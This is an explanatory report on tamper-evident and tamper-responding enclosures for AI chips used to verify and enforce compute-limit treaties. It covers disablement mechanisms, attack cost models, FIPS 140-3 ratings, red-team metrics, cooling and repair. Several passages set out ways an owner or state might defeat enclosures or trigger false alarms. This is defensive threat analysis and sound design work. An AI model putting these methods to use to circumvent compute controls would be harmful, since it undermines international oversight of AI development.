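Suppose a company has to show each December that it stayed below a limit on training. An inspector checks the seals and adds up the signed totals from the chips. If a seal is broken, the inspector rejects that chip's record and counts its full capacity as unexplained. The company therefore gains nothing by breaking the seal, even though the enclosure did not respond to the breach when it happened. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. It is also easier to build, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

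This works because the company still wants the inspector's approval in December. The inspector can't tell from an intact seal what the owner will do in January.

### A state leaves a treaty and keeps its chips

A state with 100,000 AI chips could sign a treaty not to train models above a certain size, then announce that it is leaving, expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

If the enclosures are only tamper-evident, the state can start a forbidden training run the same day. Logs, missing messages and refused signatures only confirm what the state has already announced. Erasing keys might deny it access to foreign models stored on the chips, but it can still train its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls this unrestricted capacity a "compute overhang" and warns that it could lead to a sudden and dangerous race.

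If the guarantee processor enforces the limit and accepts new rules only with the other parties' signatures, leaving the treaty does not change the rules on the chips. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that each device could stop working unless it regularly installs a signed update, for example every three months. The other parties could then withhold the update, and all 100,000 chips would stop within three months.

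Nobody has tampered with an enclosure so far, but the tamper response matters once the state tries to bypass the guarantee processor. If the response only erases keys, the state loses the ability to sign attestations, which it no longer needs, and may gain an unrestricted chip. If the response disables the chip instead, the state gains nothing from a failed attempt.

The state can fail many times and still succeed, however. Petrie and Aarne expect that it might assign thousands of experts to the problem. Suppose it starts with 100,000 chips and the experts destroy 1,000 while developing a method. If the method then works 90% of the time, the state ends up with 89,100 unrestricted chips, and if it works 10% of the time, 9,900. How well permanent disablement works therefore depends on how reliably the enclosure triggers it. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software could be worse, because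 exploiting it might remove the restrictions on every chip without anyone opening an enclosure.

#### Could quick detection be enough?

Some treaties might survive without disablement if the other parties would notice a violation quickly and respond in kind. Aarne and Petrie model this as a choice between keeping the agreement, which has a value of 1, and starting a race for dominance in AI. Breaking the agreement is irrational if

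*W*(1 − *r*)*p* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning the race, *r* the risk that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *p* the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing the race has a value of zero. With *W* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 0.74. Quick detection should keep *p* near 0.5, because the others can restart their own programmes almost at once.

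The limit on *p* is sensitive to the assumptions, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. Aarne and Petrie also point out that in this model, a state that secretly found a way around binding rules would be free while its rivals were still bound, so its *p* could be much higher than under a treaty that relies on verification alone. States that make their own chips could also leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, although that would give the others time to react.

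The example supports permanently disabling the chips if a treaty has to constrain a state even after it withdraws. If the parties mainly need early warning, "all OK" messages and inspections may be a better choice.

### Ways to disable a chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "tamper-proof" chips as tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement. It rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they will take one to five years. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to permanently disable a chip.

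The simplest way to disable the chip is to use large capacitors that charge while the accelerator is running. When the sensors detect tampering, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage that those parts cannot withstand. The main chip needs no redesign, so this option is suitable for retrofitting. But capacitors slowly lose their charge, so an owner could unplug the server and wait for them to drain. The enclosure would need a battery to keep them charged, or would have to respond before the charge ran out.

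*Antifuses* are connections on the chip that stay open until a high voltage permanently closes them. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and design it to work only if they are in a particular pattern. When tampering is detected, the pattern would be permanently changed. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but it can't be added to existing chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also notes that writing to antifuses depends on a high-voltage source outside them, which an attacker might disable first.

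The most experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material on the chip that produces intense local heat. Petrie and Aarne do not say whether existing accelerators could be retrofitted with it. *Pyrotechnical safety-critical system*, a project summary from France's research funding agency (ANR), indicates how mature the technology is. Earlier French work showed that such a material could destroy a bare memory chip. Researchers on the project have 30 months to produce a device that works in realistic conditions, and they still have to establish how stable the material is and how to avoid damaging nearby parts. An external command will trigger the device, so later work would have to connect it to tamper sensors.

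Physical destruction has been tried on an AI accelerator. In tests described in the talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), licensed specialists set off small explosive charges on Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU. Of eight arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three had little or no clear effect. The tests did not include a tamper sensor or a running server. Any real product would need safe containment, trained staff, and permits for storage and shipping, so this is a poor fit for an ordinary data centre.

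All these mechanisms have to work even when the owner cuts the power. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests batteries, a power supply during shipping, or a fail-safe that needs electricity to hold back the destructive response. The fail-safe destroys the chip whenever it loses power, including when a battery runs out in a warehouse.

#### A chip that needs permission to run

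*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design that doesn't need a destructive trigger. Each of the chip's security blocks starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, adds to it when it receives a valid licence, and subtracts from it with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls. An attacker can't keep the chip running by cutting power or communications, because both leave it without permission to run.

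Aarne and Petrie argue that licences could also help when a government claims to have lost chips, which it might do to hide them from inspectors. If the other parties can refuse to license the missing chips, they have less reason to worry about whether the claim is true.

Licensing also creates a risk for honest owners, whose chips need licences too. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, all the chips would stop permanently. The off-switch paper recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection.

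### When losing a key disables the chip

An enclosure PUF loses its key when the wall is damaged. The chip's arithmetic circuits work without a key, so this loss permanently disables the chip only if the key protects something that the chip cannot run without and that the owner cannot get elsewhere. If it does, the enclosure can disable the chip without a battery or a destructive device.

According to IBM's installation manual (2021) for the 4769, a cryptographic card for servers, any tamper alarm erases the card's device key, and the card can never operate again without it. The card once had the highest rating under the older US standard FIPS 140-2, but NIST's *Certificate #4079* is now historical because that standard has been retired. The key proves that the card is genuine, so a card without one has little value to a bank, but an AI chip without its key could still be very valuable to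 a state that wants to train models.

Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the accelerator's firmware with the PUF key, so that a damaged wall would leave the chip without usable firmware. But all chips of the same model can normally run the same firmware, so the state in the treaty example would need only one unencrypted copy for all 100,000 chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

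The key could instead protect the chip's tuned coefficients, the settings that adjust its circuits. If these differ from chip to chip, a set leaked from one chip will not unlock the others. But an owner who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work out new settings for each chip. Either method might stop a thief or a small company. Against a state, a PUF key protects secrets better than it protects rules on future use.

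### Accidents and sabotage

According to the 4769 manual, an attack and an accident both permanently destroy the card's key. IBM tells customers to store cards between 1 and 60 °C to protect the key, so they can't be kept in an unheated warehouse in a cold winter.

The number of AI chips disabled by a false alarm depends on the size of the enclosure. A false alarm would disable four GPUs if the enclosure held one tray of an NVL72, and 72 if it held the whole rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one. But every added sensor could also cause a false alarm. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms but make the system easier to defeat.

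A designer could also copy Thales' graded approach. An unusual temperature might pause the chip until an inspection, while a severed mesh would disable it permanently. This seems sensible for most uses, though an attacker would then try to keep every reading within the range that only pauses the chip.

Somebody may also trigger the tamper response on purpose. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a backdoor in the design and use a signal or timer to sabotage a rival's accelerators. Such an attack could disable a country's AI chips at the start of a crisis.

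Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper detection and response separate from the guarantee processor. That processor has to receive messages and updates, so a hacker might take control of it. If it has no connection to the circuit that erases the keys or disables the chip, the hacker cannot use it to trigger that circuit.

Separation does not protect the sensors from their surroundings. A hacker who took over the building's cooling system could overheat the enclosures until their temperature sensors triggered the alarm, without sending any of them a command. An employee with a drill could trigger the alarm in one enclosure at a time. Separation also does not remove a timer that somebody hid in the response circuit at the factory. And a hacker in control of the guarantee processor could still make it reject all work, which would stop the chips until the owner restored it.

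If an alarm threshold turns out to be too strict, the manufacturer can correct it remotely only if the response circuit accepts updates, but an update channel would give hackers a way in.

Testing a destructive response ruins the chip, so manufacturers can't test every chip they sell. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. For 100,000 chips, that means 100 tests. Even if the response worked in every test, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, in which case it would fail to disable about 3,000 of the chips if they were all attacked.

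## How strong must an enclosure be, and how strong are existing ones?

An enclosure is strong enough if breaking it costs an attacker more than they would gain. Petrie and Aarne apply this test to flexHEG, which they think only has to make cheating unattractive to most actors in most circumstances. The strength required therefore depends on who is attacking and how many devices they need to open. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, nobody had publicly broken the enclosures with the highest US security rating, but they thought states could probably do it, at a cost per device they could not estimate.

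### Who might attack

Petrie and Aarne consider four settings.

| Setting | Attacker | Does it need secrecy? | Devices it must compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic oversight** | An AI company under regulation | Yes | Enough to matter, but few enough to report as lost |
| **Treaty verification** | A state that claims to comply | Yes | Usually thousands |
| **Treaty enforcement** | A state that cheats secretly or leaves openly | Only until it breaks the treaty openly | Thousands, perhaps millions |
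| **Protection of a developer's models** | A foreign spy, a criminal or a rogue employee | Until it has the weights | Perhaps one |

A company can trust only a few employees with a plan to cheat, so it will prefer methods it can explain away. It might buy information about a firmware flaw, or secretly connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. A stronger enclosure prevents neither, so for domestic oversight there is little point in making the enclosure much harder to defeat than the software inside it.

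A state under a verification treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to defeating the enclosure, and its intelligence services have experience of such work. It may also have helped to design the enclosure and left a weakness in it. But it has to hide the operation from foreign spies and its own whistleblowers. A state that breaks a treaty openly doesn't need to hide the work, and can set up workshops to process its chips in bulk.

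When the aim is to protect a model from theft, the owner of the chips wants the enclosure to work and can add guards, cameras and locked doors. But a thief needs to succeed only once. Developers often split a large model across several chips, but a thief could open one server that holds the whole model or extract a key that decrypts all of it.

### A simple cost model

The cost of compromising *n* devices is roughly

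*C* = *F* + *cn*

where *F* is the fixed cost of developing a method, including staff, equipment and devices to practise on, and *c* is the cost of applying it to each device. Nobody has published these costs for an AI chip's enclosure, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose *F* is $20 million and *c* is $10,000.

| Devices | Total cost | Average cost per device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.01 million | $20.01 million |
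| 100 | $21 million | $210,000 |
| 10,000 | $120 million | $12,000 |

If a model's weights are worth $100 million to a thief, stealing them once pays for the whole attack. Making each device ten times as expensive to open would hardly help, because it would raise the thief's total cost by less than 0.5%. The designer has to raise the attack's fixed cost instead.

To defeat a limit on computing, an attacker must break into many more devices. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for the H100, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. One unrestricted chip would need about 8,000 years, while 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months. In this case, the cost per device matters most. Raising it from $10,000 to $100,000 would increase the total for 10,000 chips from $120 million to just over $1 billion.

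Even that might not deter a state. If it already owns 10,000 restricted chips and unrestricted ones cost $40,000 each, unlocking its own for $120 million would save $280 million over buying replacements. Unlocking is cheaper than buying for any number of chips above about 670. If export controls prevent the state from buying chips at all, it will compare the cost of unlocking with the value of the AI system it wants to build, which could be far higher.

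Petrie and Aarne mention the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made secret violations harder without perfect verification. This precedent offers little reassurance, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

#### Failures, larger enclosures and time

Failed attempts can cost more than the work itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a failure destroys a chip worth *K*, the expected cost of obtaining *n* working chips is

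*C* = *F* + (*n*/*p*) × [*c* + (1 − *p*)*K*]

If half the attacks succeeded and each chip cost $40,000, the state would have to attack about 20,000 devices to get 10,000. This would cost $620 million in total, about five times the cost without failures. An enclosure that reliably destroys the chip can therefore deter attacks much better than one with the same wall and a weaker response.

Larger enclosures lower the attacker's cost per GPU. If the $10,000 opens an entire NVL72 rack with 72 GPUs, the state needs to open only 139 enclosures, and its total cost falls from $120 million to $21.4 million. Each rack would have to cost about $720,000 to open to bring the total back to $120 million.

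Time may constrain a state that has to work in secret more than money does. If each device takes 20 hours at a specialised workstation, 10,000 devices will occupy 50 workstations around the clock for five and a half months. A state that violates openly can buy more workstations to finish sooner, but each additional machine and operator increases the risk that a secret effort will be discovered.

A remotely exploitable software flaw would bring *c* close to zero, so attacking a million devices would cost little more than attacking one.

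### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is the closest thing to a public scale of enclosure strength. A manufacturer submits a module to an independent laboratory, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the laboratory's report. The table combines the physical requirements listed in atsec's *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019) with later details from atsec and AMD. Each level adds requirements to those of the previous level.

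| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| **1** | Ordinary production-grade components |
| **2** | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows evidence of tampering |
| **3** | A strong enclosure or coating, detection and response on covers and doors, protection against probing through openings, and individually identifiable seals |
| **4** | Detection and response around the whole module, and protection against unusual conditions and deliberately induced faults |

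Level 3 requires a response when the lid is opened, but it doesn't require sensors across the whole wall. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects intrusion from any direction. An owner who has the device in its own workshop can choose where to cut, so level 4 is the relevant one for AI governance if the enclosure has to respond to an attack.

Levels 3 and 4 also deal with attackers who force a module outside its normal temperature or voltage range. AMD explains that a level 3 manufacturer can either build in protection or rigorously test the module to show that it remains secure. A level 4 manufacturer must build in the protection and also guard against induced faults, such as the voltage disturbances that can defeat secure boot. atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024) lists this fault protection among the changes from the previous standard. Interpretation of the rules is still developing,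 and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing published on 20 November 2026.

#### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that a module meets the standard's requirements, but not how much the module would cost to break, which is the figure required for the cost model. That cost could differ a hundredfold between two level 4 modules.

NIST warns in *Validated Modules* that the programme does not assess a module's supply chain or its suppliers' reliability, reputation or ownership. It also does not verify the manufacturers' product descriptions. A state worried about a hidden backdoor would therefore learn little from the certificate.

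Certification also applies to particular versions. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for an IBM module, lists ten hardware part numbers with matching firmware, and the rating holds only when the module operates in its approved mode. AI servers receive frequent firmware updates, so a similar scheme for them would need a fast way to approve changes.

A module's overall level can differ from its physical security level, because the standard also covers software, authentication and other areas. Apple, for example, has submitted modules whose names indicate level 2 overall but level 3 for physical security. A verifier should look up the physical security level separately.

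The main gap for treaty enforcement is that a module can pass by erasing its keys, which would not stop an AI accelerator from training a forbidden model.

### Which devices have the highest rating?

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, made by IBM and the smaller company Private Machines. IBM's are plug-in cards. Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is a stand-alone unit, which makes it somewhat closer in form to a sealed server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the unit as an enclosure that erases its secrets immediately when someone tampers with it.

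That count no longer reflects current certification. The ENFORCER R1 and IBM's 4769 and 4770 earned their ratings under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST had announced that certificates under that standard would move to its historical list after 21 September 2026. US agencies should not put modules on that list into new systems, though they may still buy them for existing ones.

A certificate can become historical even if nobody has broken the module. NIST's *Certificate #3164* shows that an earlier IBM card, the 4767, moved to the historical list only because its certificate expired.

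Replacements are under review for FIPS 140-3. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included two versions of the IBM 4770 and a module from the German company Utimaco. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* says the company is seeking level 4 for its module. The list does not give security levels, so it doesn't show what rating any of the modules will receive.

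The status of Private Machines' next model, the ENFORCER R2, is less clear. It was waiting for review in September 2025, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that tracks certification data. It was not among the 172 modules that NIST displayed in November 2026. NIST may have certified it, the company may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine entries that NIST does not display.

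None of the devices named here is an AI accelerator, so a level 4 certificate for a sealed AI server would be a significant step.

### What the public record shows

The lack of publicly known breaks is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that existing enclosures are secure. Manufacturers' secrecy makes independent research difficult, and an intelligence service that found a way in would have good reason to hide it. Defences may also be better than the public knows, since Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced ones.

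In one well-known failure, researchers at Cambridge University extracted a secret key from the IBM 4758, the card with the urethane membrane described earlier. They exploited a fault in the card's software, without breaching the enclosure. A guarantee processor could fail in the same way.

Seals have a poorer record than top-rated modules. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Roger Johnston, Anthony Garcia and Adam Pacheco as evidence that people can defeat some Cold War seals of the kind used to monitor nuclear materials. Petrie and Aarne conclude that seals would work better alongside cameras and other defences, and that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would still be hard to hide.

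If inspectors' mistakes are independent, an owner who opens more enclosures is more likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors check every seal and have a 5% chance of noticing each defeated one. An owner who opens one enclosure has a 95% chance of escaping notice, but one who opens 100 has only a 0.6% chance of escaping notice entirely. However, if the owner has a method that leaves no trace the inspectors know how to recognise, all 100 enclosures will pass.

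Evidence from existing devices may also transfer poorly to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. They also warn that security components would become much more attractive targets if governments relied on them to control AI. A design that has withstood years of use in banks may never have faced an attacker with that much to gain.

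Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures. This is expert opinion rather than a test result, but it is plausible given the difference in resources between states and enclosure developers. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years. A state with 200 specialists could do ten person-years of work in less than three weeks.

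If they are right, an enclosure alone cannot protect a valuable model from a determined state, because breaking into one device is enough to steal it. An enclosure could still support a limit on computing if breaking into each device costs a lot. That cost is unknown, so nobody can yet say whether existing enclosures would be good enough for a treaty.

### Secret or open designs?

Manufacturers often keep the details of their enclosures secret, whereas cryptographers usually publish their algorithms and rely on the secrecy of the key. Attackers have a greater advantage against hardware than against cryptography, and an attacker who knows where the sensors are can plan around them.

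In the cost model, secrecy mostly raises the fixed cost. Suppose it adds $10 million. A thief who needs one device then pays about $30 million instead of $20 million, or 50% more. A state that needs 10,000 devices pays $130 million instead of $120 million, or 8% more. The state could also learn the design by taking apart some of its thousands of devices, and an employee of the manufacturer might leak it. Secrecy is therefore more useful against thieves than against the owners of the chips.

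It also keeps out people who could find mistakes before the enclosures are delivered. A manufacturer can fix software after delivery, but it may never be able to fix a weakness in the walls of 100,000 sealed enclosures. A government also has little reason to trust an enclosure that its own experts are not allowed to study.

Bounties are one way to find weaknesses early. Petrie and Aarne cite a challenge in which Raspberry Pi, a British computer company, invited the public to extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. Entrants succeeded, and Raspberry Pi published the results.

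This approach would be harder with AI hardware. An RP2350 costs about a dollar, so anyone can afford to ruin a few, but a sealed AI server would be far too expensive for most researchers. The organiser would have to supply samples, perhaps with a cheap heater in place of the accelerator. A prize of thousands of dollars also wouldn't tempt someone who could sell the method to a government for millions. If nobody claims the prize, the enclosure has probably withstood attacks by hobbyists and some academics, but it might not withstand an attack by a state.

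A reasonable compromise is to publish the design before deployment and keep only the differences between individual devices secret. The Immler cover shows that this is possible, because its design is public but every cover gives a different key. Organisers could give professional attackers the full documentation and delay publishing any successful method until the manufacturer has fixed the weakness. Hostile states would then get the design without any effort, but this matters less if they would own the devices anyway.

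### What a red team should measure

Petrie and Aarne recommend testing flexHEG with red teams, which are groups that attack a system on behalf of its designers or buyers. Reporting only whether the team got in would be of limited use, as two imaginary enclosures illustrate.

| | Fixed cost | Cost per device | Total for 1 device | Total for 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enclosure A** | $20 million | $10,000 | $20.01 million | $120 million |
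| **Enclosure B** | $2 million | $200,000 | $2.2 million | $2.002 billion |

A red team with a budget of $5 million would break B but not A, so a buyer would probably choose A. That is the right choice for protecting a model. But an attacker who needs more than about 95 devices would have to spend more to defeat B, so B is much better for enforcing a limit on computing.

The team should therefore continue after its first success. It should record how much money, time and equipment the first device took, how many samples it ruined, and how much each further device cost. It should also test whether ordinary technicians can repeat the method, since a state could not process 10,000 devices if each one needed a leading expert.

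Establishing reliability takes many repetitions. If the team opens 20 further devices without a failure, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as about 86%. The team should also give inspectors a mix of opened and untouched devices to measure how often the inspectors notice the tampering and how often they wrongly accuse an honest owner.

A report that a test found no weaknesses is informative only if it states how much effort the testers made. For example, knowing that six specialists with full documentation and 30 samples failed in a year gives a buyer some idea of the minimum effort a successful attack would take. The samples should also have the power, data and cooling connections of the finished product, because a test on a fully closed box would not cover the openings that an AI server needs.

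## Can sealed AI hardware be cooled, repaired and built at scale?

Nobody has publicly shown a working tamper-sensing enclosure around a current AI accelerator, but heat is probably not the main obstacle, because liquid can carry it out through fairly small openings. Repairs are harder than cooling, because a sealed rack of 72 GPUs might have a hardware fault about once a month. Alarms also have to be extremely reliable in a large fleet. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the public evidence in December 2026 suggests enclosures will miss that date.

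### How much to put in one enclosure

The table compares possible enclosures for Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The wall areas are rough estimates.

| Enclosure around | Wall area | GPUs exposed by one breach | Repair | Retrofit | Links that need encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip** | 0.01 m² | 1 | Replace the sealed chip | Not possible if the sensors are part of the chip | Everything that leaves the package |
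| **Board** | 0.3 m² | 2 | Replace the sealed board | Hard, because the wall must fit around the components | Links to other boards, the switches and the network |
| **Tray** | 0.8 m² | 4 | Replace the sealed tray | Easier, because trays have standard dimensions | Links to the switches and the network |
| **Rack** | 9 m² | 72 | Open the rack, or leave failed parts inside | Easier still | Links to other racks and the management network |
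| **Data centre** | Thousands of m² | All of them | Repair as usual, under guard | Easiest | Connections to the outside world |

A rack needs less enclosure wall per GPU than a tray, about 0.13 square metres compared with 0.2. But covering the rack's 9 square metres with fine sensors would take a lot of work. The Immler cover is 140 millimetres square, so a tray would need about 40 of them and a rack about 460.

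Smaller enclosures need more encryption because more traffic crosses their walls. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. If an H100 used its own arithmetic circuits to protect its 900 gigabytes a second of traffic with nearby chips, the work would take

(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3%

of its 8-bit computing capacity. Traffic with the wider network would take about 0.5%. Traffic with the chip's own memory would take 11%, but the memory is in the same package, so even a chip-sized enclosure can hold both.

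Dedicated encryption circuits, which many network cards already have, would leave the chip's capacity free, but they would have to keep up with faster links. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 1.8 terabytes a second for connections between Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs, twice the H100's figure. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia is building encryption across the whole rack into its Rubin generation. This should make small enclosures more practical.

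The nearest commercial product to a chip-sized enclosure comes from AMD. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, so the back of the silicon faces up. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who thins the back can watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, that AMD bonds over the entire back. If somebody removes this second piece, the chip will not start. AMD plans to deliver samples in the second half of 2027, but these chips are for uses such as defence systems and network equipment, not data-centre accelerators.

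The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes a much larger metal enclosure, around eight NVL72 racks (576 GPUs), in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The enclosure would go around existing equipment and has doors for maintenance. It is mainly meant to stop the owner from smuggling data past monitors on the network cables. It relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to deter tampering, so it works better against an adversary who wants to avoid detection than against one willing to tamper openly.

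Harack and colleagues favour enclosing a pod, a group of closely connected chips such as an NVL72 rack, because large models run on many chips at once. A verifier could then monitor what enters and leaves the pod instead of every exchange inside it. They suggest leaving at least a few feet around each pod, which would make it harder to spy on from nearby equipment.

Designers can also put a sealed chip inside a larger enclosure. To alter the chip, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. Petrie and Aarne point out that the larger enclosure would make it harder to get such a tool into place.

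### Getting the heat out

A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and Nvidia rates the newer Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400. The 72 Blackwell Ultras in Supermicro's liquid-cooled GB300 NVL72 rack can together give off about 100 kilowatts, and the rack's ordinary processors and switches add more. O'Gara and colleagues note that an enclosure has to let this heat out without weakening its wall.

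#### A thin wall under the cooling plate

In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through a metal plate pressed against the chip. A designer could put the enclosure's wall between the two, so that the plate and its pipes stay outside. The wall then has to conduct all the heat. The temperature difference across it is

Δ*T* = *Pt*/(*kA*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *t* the thickness of the wall, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* the area that the heat passes through.

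Suppose 1,200 watts pass through 20 square centimetres. The plastic between the electrodes of the Immler cover is only 12 micrometres thick, but such plastic conducts only about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. That layer alone would make the chip 36 °C hotter, and the whole cover is 20 times as thick. A layer of silicon 100 micrometres thick would add only about half a degree, plus whatever the bond between the layers adds. A silicon sensor like AMD's therefore looks more suitable for this position than a plastic mesh, but it would have to keep working at the temperature of an AI accelerator.

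#### Pipes through the wall

If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, coolant can enter and leave through pipes. A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules for each degree it warms. If the water warms by 10 °C, the GPUs in an NVL72 rack, at 1,200 watts each, need about 2 litres a second, and a four-GPU tray needs 0.11 litres a second. If the water flows at 2 metres a second, the rack needs an inlet and an outlet about 36 millimetres across, and the tray needs openings of about 9 millimetres.

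Although these openings are small for the heat they carry, they are still wide enough to be useful to an attacker. In the Immler drilling tests, a 5-millimetre hole was big enough for an electromagnetic probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest protecting the opening with a layer that lets liquid through but blocks tools. An attacker who drained the pipe first would stop the cooling, which flow and temperature sensors could detect.

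Coolant pipes can also carry hidden signals. MIRI estimates that somebody could send hundreds of kilobits a second through cooling water as small changes in voltage, and ultrasound travels well through water and metal. MIRI's design breaks the connection by letting the water fall through air inside a transparent tank, which would also expose any cable hidden in the coolant line.

#### A closed loop

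The designer can instead keep the chip's coolant permanently inside the enclosure. A heat exchanger at the wall passes the heat through thin metal plates to a separate flow of water outside, so no pipe leads from the outside to the chip.

But the plates need a large area. A typical exchanger might transfer 3,000 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between the two liquids. With a difference of 5 °C, the rack would need nearly 6 square metres of plates, folded into a compact block. These thin plates are part of the enclosure's wall, so they need sensors too. The inner loop also needs a pump, and if the pump fails, somebody has to open the enclosure.

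#### Air through metal foam

In 2025 most data centres still cooled their chips with fans, according to Petrie and Aarne. Air carries much less heat than water, so a single B200 would need about 66 litres of air a second if the air warmed by 15 °C. The vents have to be large, and an open vent gives an attacker a straight path to the electronics.

Petrie and Aarne propose filling the vents with metal-coated foam. Air can wind through it, but a probe cannot go straight in, and a radio sensor inside would check that the foam's shape had not changed. The sensor would need careful calibration, because in the anti-tamper radio experiment on a Dell server, starting the fans abruptly shifted the readings. Foam also resists airflow, so the fans would have to work harder.

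For a tray or a rack, pipes through the enclosure wall look like the most practical choice, because the plumbing already exists and the wall does not have to conduct heat. The closed loop needs more parts, but it may be justified where the owner is a state that would exploit any opening.

### How often would somebody have to open it?

The best-known figures on failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024. According to Petrie and Aarne, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If all 466 were unexpected, hardware caused about 363 of them. This is an upper limit, since some interruptions may have been planned. The rate is then at most

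363 ÷ (16,000 × 54) ≈ 0.00042 per GPU per day

or about 0.15 per GPU per year.

| GPUs in the enclosure | Hardware interruptions per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 6.5 years |
| 8 | 1.2 | 10 months |
| 72 | 11 | 33 days |

Some interruptions can be fixed without opening the enclosure. A restart may clear the fault, or the broken part may be a cable or switch outside. But the figures leave out faults that did not stop the training run, such as the failure of one of several fans. They also describe an older generation of chips. Petrie and Aarne list how often maintenance is needed, and how far operators could reduce it, among the main uncertainties for flexHEG.

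#### Leaving broken parts inside

An operator could install more GPUs than it needs and leave broken ones in place. Solid-state drives similarly include spare memory that replaces worn-out sections.

Suppose one hardware interruption in ten permanently disables a GPU. A sealed rack of 72 would then lose an average of about 1.1 GPUs a year, or 4.4 in four years. Because some racks would lose more than the average, an operator that wanted to be 96% sure of having 64 working GPUs after four years would need to keep eight of the 72 as spares, or 12.5% more than the 64 it relies on. If it could use all 72 from the start and accept a gradual decline, it would lose an average of about 3% of the rack's capacity over the four years.

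Spare GPUs work better in some systems than in others. In an NVL72, every GPU connects to central switches, so the others can carry on without a broken one. Google arranges its TPUs, the AI chips it designs, in a grid where data passes from neighbour to neighbour, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one dead chip would disrupt the routes between the others. Spare GPUs do not help if a shared part fails, such as a pump or a power converter. It makes sense to keep such parts outside the enclosure where possible and to install duplicates of any that must stay inside.

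#### Repairs under supervision

Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector from the verifier's side could watch each repair. The inspectors' workload would depend on how many faults require a repair inside an enclosure. At the Llama 3 rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have up to about 15,000 hardware interruptions a year. Inspectors would attend about four repairs a day if one in ten interruptions required a repair inside an enclosure, and 42 a day if all of them did.

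With sealed trays, the operator could swap a faulty tray for another sealed one without waiting for an inspector, then send the faulty tray to a workshop that both sides monitor. Harack and colleagues propose a shared workshop of this kind for data centres built into shipping containers. Engineers from both sides would inspect the hardware together, because each side might suspect the other of altering it during a private inspection. After the repair, they would have to take a new reference measurement of the enclosure wall.

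Sealed racks and containers are harder to move, and the owner loses the use of every working GPU inside while they are away for repair. Harack and colleagues expect a container's operator to plan for a certain number of failures so that the container needs fewer trips.

A dishonest owner could also use repairs to hide tampering. It could break a few chips on purpose to have the enclosures opened, or disconnect a working chip and report that it had failed. Harack and colleagues stress that AI chips fail too often for an unresponsive chip to be reliable evidence of tampering. They recommend also checking other data, such as camera footage, power readings and movement recorded by accelerometers. The verifier could also compare failure rates across sites. If one site reports three times as many dead trays as similar sites, inspectors should find out why.

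### False alarms across a fleet

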